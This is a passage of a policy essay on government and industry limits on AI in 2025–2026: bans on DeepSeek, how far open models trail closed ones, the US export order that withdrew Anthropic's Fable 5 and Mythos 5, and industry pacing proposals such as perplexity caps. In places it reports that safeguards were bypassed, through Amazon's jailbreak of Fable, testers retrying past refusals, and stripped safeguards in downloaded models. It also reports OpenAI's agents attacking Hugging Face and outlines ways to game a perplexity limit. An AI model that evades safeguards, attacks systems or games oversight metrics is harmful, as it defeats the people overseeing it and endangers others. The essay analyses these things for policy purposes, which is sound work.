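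The losses found in Italy also don't carry over to a pause in training, because Italians lost a tool they were already using. A pause would leave existing models online, so programmers and analysts could keep working as before. The loss would be whatever better models could have done had they arrived sooner, and that can't be measured by comparing Italy with France in April 2023.

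## Bans on DeepSeek and models that can be downloaded

Italy's 2023 order worked on OpenAI because only OpenAI could run ChatGPT, and it wanted its Italian users back. Neither was true of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. Its chatbot app soon overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model without the company's app or permission. Regulators and governments acted against the app within days, mainly over where it sent users' data.

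### Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed the app from Italian app stores. They also said the GDPR did not apply to them. The authority found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but that the website still worked for people with accounts. On 30 January its board banned DeepSeek from processing the data of anyone in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

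DeepSeek's legal argument that it had never entered the Italian market was weak. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union, and DeepSeek had been offering its app in Italy's app stores and had only just withdrawn it.

The board used the same power as in 2023, but this time it called the limitation "definitive" and set no conditions for lifting it. It objected to DeepSeek's English-only privacy policy, the missing legal basis for each use of data, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the European Union. DeepSeek later added a section on European law to its privacy policy and appointed a representative in late May. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force in January 2026. The order does not require internet providers to block the website, so it relies on the cooperation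 of companies that say the law doesn't apply to them.

DeepSeek took its app off Korean app stores on 15 February 2025 at the request of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. This stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, as the commission explained in Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

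RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the commission then found DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. The data included the full text of people's prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, the commission told DeepSeek to delete the data it had transferred, improve its security and privacy policy, and establish a legal presence in the country.

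The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had partially accepted the recommendations, but Christakis and Raj report that the recommendations now bind the company like formal orders. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

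Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement. The commission also gave the company a clear way to return to the market. DeepSeek had already said it didn't want the Italian market, so losing it was not much of a threat.

### Bans on official devices

Other governments restricted only their own staff, on grounds of security. Christakis and Raj list many such bans, including these from 2025:

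| Place | Who acted, and on what basis | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Navy, in a memorandum citing security and ethical concerns | Any use of DeepSeek's models for work, and personal use |
| Virginia | The governor, by executive order | The app on state devices and networks, including those of public universities |
| Australia | The Home Affairs secretary, in a national-security directive | All DeepSeek products on federal government systems |
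| Belgium | A minister, after a risk assessment by the national cybersecurity centre | The app on federal employees' work devices |
| Czech Republic | The government, after a formal warning under its cybersecurity law | Use in state administration |

The public could still use DeepSeek in all these places, and no government in the table appears to have lifted its ban by January 2026. A bill to remove DeepSeek from all US federal devices had not passed by then.

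The bans did not stop DeepSeek from growing worldwide. Downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft estimates that give DeepSeek 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia. Neither country had a ban, so the figures don't show that bans failed where they applied. DeepSeek's share stayed low in the West, which could be due to the bans or to ChatGPT's head start.

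### The same model without the app

Publishing the weights makes the privacy problem easier to solve. A company in Milan that runs R1 on its own machines sends no prompts to China, and the Italian order does not restrict it. India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers for the whole country, after security checks. Independent hosting companies already sell access to DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI tested a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 through one of them, Fireworks.

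This change of host does not help a government worried about what a model can do, because the abilities come with the weights. Full-sized R1 is too large for an ordinary home computer, but developers can train smaller models on its outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A model trained this way with 32 billion weights, small enough for a good home graphics card if compressed, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%.

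A state still has several ways to restrict a downloadable model. App stores are the easiest to reach, but they may not act on a request. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The notices were not binding, and both companies left the app in their German stores. Christakis doubts the commissioner's legal reasoning, because under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not making an international "transfer" of it.

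Hosting companies matter more for the largest models. Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, so most users have to rent access to it. A state could bar hosts on its territory from serving such a model and download sites there from offering its files. It can also control its own staff's use of downloaded copies. Following US Department of Energy requirements, the University of Idaho banned DeepSeek's open-weight models from department-owned devices, even if the models never contact a server in China.

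Import controls are much less useful. Customs officers can stop a machine with the model installed, but people can also download the weights over the internet. At half a byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

No state can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and people can remove the model's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks. The testers got round the refusals by trying a few more times. A ban after a model's release could still deter law-abiding companies from using it, but would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

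### How far open models trail closed ones

A government that acts only against closed models therefore needs to know how soon an open one will match them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high as a given open model on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model on the index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

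Other measurements give longer gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI averages the gap over every day in a period, and its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a separate estimate for hacking and other cyber skills. CAISI, a US government testing centre, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

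| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open model (Amazon's Ergo), December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
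| Epoch AI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the usual gap. The private tests are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. The gap is also wider if you count closed models that companies have built but not released.

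If every closed developer had stopped training and releasing models in December 2026 while open developers continued at the same pace, people could have downloaded a model as good as the best public closed one within about three to ten months. Stopping closed models alone would therefore delay the spread of a capability by less than a year.

That estimate assumes that open developers don't depend on closed models' progress, but they do to some extent. Many of them have about a tenth of the leading companies' compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. They make up some of the difference by copying methods and training on stronger models' outputs. By the essay's guess, training on outputs could reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, and methods improve sixfold a year as Ho and colleagues estimate, losing that reduction would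 set open developers back by about seven months.

The design of a pause would determine how much of this help it removes. If companies stopped training but kept their existing models online, competitors could continue learning from those models until they caught up. Competitors can't train on the outputs of a model that its developer never releases, although they may still learn what is possible from news of what it can do.

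There is some evidence that open developers can improve their models without copying American ones. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. But the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its post-training, and Moonshot released K3 before the defences were tightened. This suggests that open developers can keep improving on their own for a few months, but it is weak evidence about what would happen during a pause lasting years.

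### Should developers be free to publish weights?

The best argument for restricting the release of weights is that nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it the same day. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

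Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models too, on terms that no company or government can suddenly change. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let safety researchers study a model's internals. Christakis and Raj say restricting DeepSeek may leave Europe more dependent on American AI companies.

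Both arguments are strong, and the right answer probably depends on the capability. A better translation model gives attackers little help. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, delaying its release by some months would let defenders use closed models to fix those flaws before anyone could download a model that can do the same. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. Withholding the model permanently would be harder to justify, because most of the flaws found during the delay should eventually be fixed.

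Developers can also change a model before they release it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened its model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. This keeps most of the benefits of openness, but someone with enough data and compute could try to train the missing skills back in.

A country that restricted the release of weights would also have to deal with models from abroad. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December 2026. If the United States had forbidden its own companies to publish weights, the best model available for download would have been the same.

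## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, restricted one of its own, whereas Italy and the countries that banned DeepSeek had all acted against foreign developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all customers. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable the next day.

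### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A serious failure of those safeguards might have given anyone with an account access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

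Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised this with the White House on 11 June, after officials had asked the company for feedback. Senior officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

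Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials gave their reasons in public. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

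Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

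Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that many other cybersecurity experts thought the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

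This technique therefore seems a weak reason to withdraw the model. A better argument for the order is that Amazon had reported one bypass within two days of the release, so more serious ones might follow. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

The order may also have had a political motive. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military use of its models, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the suspicion that officials didn't really fear the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The public evidence can't settle this, but a government worried only about the abilities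 in Amazon's report would have had reason to restrict GPT-5.5 too.

### An export licence for a chatbot

The order covered foreign people wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the export rules, that means almost anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A geoblock like the one OpenAI had used in Italy would not have been enough, because an internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. It could not have identified a French student in Boston, for example, as foreign. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one, so Americans lost access as well.

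US export law covers physical goods such as weapons and chips, and also "technology", which can be intangible. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. New controls normally go through public drafting and comment, but the Commerce Department can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular item. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but until it had one, giving a foreigner access to either model risked prosecution.

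Whether the law allowed this depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, but they stay on the company's servers when someone uses the model over the internet. A control on the weights alone would have restricted foreign employees who work directly with them, but not customers. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could also count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed for a cyberattack. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter named the two models, not dangerous answers.

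Treating remote access to the models as an export contradicted the Commerce Department's own advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which the department would hardly need if it already had that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, yet the letter applied to Canadians and Britons too.

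The government could reply that access to a model lets a rival copy some of its abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do. Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel in ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. The parallel is strong, and if the possibility of copying were enough to trigger the rule, serving any capable model to a foreigner could count as an export.

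Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company what it most wanted but left it unclear whether the order had been lawful. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

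### What Anthropic agreed to

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. This was easier than restoring access to Fable 5, because the government could approve a short list of organisations by name. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models.

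OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 during the same weeks, also under restrictions that the government had requested:

| From | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | None |
| 12 June | None | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about others | About 20 partners |
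| 9 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about others | The public |

To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change also made Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic made broader commitments to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and compute for joint research, and help write a voluntary safety standard for the industry. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for bypasses. The scale would measure how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack,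 and how hard it is to discover.

A common scale could have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed about whether a bypass was trivial or serious. Most of the other commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government. None of the commitments limits how capable Anthropic's next model can be or when the company can train it.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the government couldn't sustain the restriction while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. Their availability was certainly a weakness of the order, but the government lifted it after Anthropic fixed the problem the government had complained about, so the reversal could equally mean that the pressure worked.

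### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. It gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for models that pass a threshold, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

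The framework was not ready when OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and the officials asked it to start with a small group. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI accepted the request in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The broad release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

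The administration finished the framework in early August and briefed the leading companies on it, but didn't publish it. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the framework asks developers of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities to submit them for testing before release. Those developers are probably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. American open-weight models are exempt, and the framework was never meant for Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3.

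These gaps matter little for a short review, because the best open models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones. A 30-day review would usually end well before anyone could download an equivalent open model.

### Is this licensing?

The executive order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created such a requirement in practice. The administration used export controls against a company that had refused a request. Two weeks later a competitor complied with a similar request, then waited for permission to launch. Companies that expect punishment for releasing a model without the government's approval have reason to seek it even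 if no law requires them to.

Conner's view extends beyond the president's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary when Trump signed the order. Industry executives also told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

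The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same report says the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. Lutnick also undermined the denial in a post reproduced in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, where he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

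The handling of Mythos 5 also suggests that approval had become normal. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have the model, even though it no longer needed a licence to add them. It may have wanted this cooperation for its own reasons.

For the most capable closed models, the arrangement looks like licensing in practice, but it lacks the published standards and right of appeal that a licensing system would normally have. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still secret, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether companies were allowed to share them with other governments. Conner worries that a president could use it to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

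Many critics of the process still want the government to have some power to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable.

### Customers, allies and rivals

Most customers probably lost little. Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed online, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. But the organisations using Mythos to defend their systems had no equally capable substitute. Some were outside the United States, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber defences. The partial reopening on 26 June was for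 American organisations, so foreign partners had to wait longer.

Nobody seems to have measured these losses, and the method that economists used in Italy wouldn't work for a worldwide withdrawal.

Competitors quickly saw an opportunity in other countries' dependence on American AI. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that the order angered Europeans and that Chinese competitors gained ground. Most of this evidence comes from commentators and from companies with a commercial interest. It shows that companies used the dependence in their marketing, but not how many customers switched.

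The order did little to help Anthropic's American rivals in the short term. The government also restricted the new model from OpenAI, which might have expected to win Fable's customers.

### The developer's government

A government with power over an AI developer can restrict access much more than one with power only over users. Italy's order led OpenAI to cut off one country, and people there could get around the block with a VPN. The US order removed two models from every country, so a VPN didn't help. The United States did this with a single letter to Anthropic. The letter was aimed at foreigners, but US citizens lost access too.

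Neither government stopped training. Lutnick's order applied to two finished models, and Anthropic could still work on their successors. According to Raschka's dates, it had released Fable 5.1 by the start of September. The order could have slowed that work slightly, because many of Anthropic's researchers are foreign and could not legally use its best models for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that this restriction might even have kept some of them from fixing the safeguards that worried the government.

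That side effect could also be used to disrupt training. Frontier companies employ many foreigners, so requiring a licence to work with an unfinished model's weights could make a training run much harder to staff. But it would not stop a run staffed entirely by Americans, and it could drive foreign researchers to laboratories abroad.

The voluntary framework also takes effect late, when a company is preparing to release a model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objects that the most capable models are ones companies have just finished training and have not disclosed. A company could use such a model for months to build the next one before the government's 30 days began.

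## AI companies' 2026 proposals to slow down together

The US review framework covered only finished models, shortly before their release. In the second half of 2026, the staff and then the heads of several AI companies proposed limits that would apply during development and bind their competitors too. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work without waiting for an agreement.

### Why a company rarely slows alone

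Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, on an invented scale.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races either way, and B does the same for the same reason. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 by both slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

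Now suppose, as Grace did, that a reckless race could end in disaster. If both companies believe this, racing alone might be worth only 2:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still races if it expects B to race, but prefers to slow if it expects B to slow. This is an assurance game, and it can end with both racing or both slowing. If A thinks B will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $3p$ to A on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so slowing is better when $p$ is above one half. The threshold rises with more rivals. If there are four, each deciding independently, and any one could spoil the slowdown, A has to be about 84% sure that each will slow.

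In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves nothing, because A would race even if it could see B slowing. A law can change A's choice if the expected penalty for racing is more than 2. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 4. In the assurance game, verification might be enough, because A would slow if it were confident that B would too. A law would still help each company predict what the others will do, but its penalties could be small.

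Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so A can slow for as long as B does and go back to racing if B cheats. With the payoffs in the first table, that threat works if each company values the next round at least half as much as the current one and notices cheating quickly. But the threat is weakest when a slowdown matters most, because a company that expects its next model to win the race for good has no later rounds to lose.

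OpenAI's safety framework already includes a similar threat. The Rundown AI reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

### From a staff statement to draft legislation

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies described this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

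Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge is useful in itself in an assurance game, because each company learns that the others might also prefer to slow down. Meta's Shengjia Zhao warned that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

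The companies' leaders took up the idea in September. Pachocki wrote that he expected labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told his staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

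Amodei then published the first of his two essays on pacing. One of his reasons for pacing was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. OpenAI's figures support this. Fortune (2026) reports that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. But people were still directing the research. The agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help at least once, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

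His other reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He argued that every company should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
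2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would provide the verification that both games require. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' independence. Unless a law protects them, a company that invited them can send them away if it dislikes what they find, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

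The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, the day AI executives were due to meet President Trump. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Two months later, he was still asking Congress to make them compulsory.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would limit some of the internal use that the government's framework does not restrict. He also wanted individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

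Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal included a way to measure progress, which is a first step, but without a checker or a penalty it would change little in either game.

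### Limits based on perplexity

That measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

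$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that companies agree not to go below.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

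A limit would have to be precise, because the loss is now falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's models would take 11 months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but about seven weeks at the recent rate.

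Perplexity's big advantage over a cap on compute is that it reflects pre-training improvements whether they come from more chips or better methods.

But it does not count improvements from reinforcement learning. Replying on 4 December, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a combined capability score that Anthropic calculates. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores:

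| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning.

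Kaplan also worries that companies could make the score worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that immediately. A subtler version might give a probability of $10^{-20}$ to a rare token that makes up one in a thousand of the tokens in the test. That alone would add about 0.046 to the average loss, enough to make the model look three and a half months less advanced at OpenAI's recent rate.

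Comparing companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one company's system divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other's into 250, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. The companies would also need a shared test, since OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create such a test fairly easily.

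Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This seems his most serious objection, because auditors can catch manipulated scores, but a company could shift its effort to a riskier kind of training without breaking the rule.

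Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Freezing training compute would have a similar effect, based on Ho and colleagues' figures. Ivanov stresses that the result may not transfer to closed models, particularly if a cap made post-training the only way to make progress.

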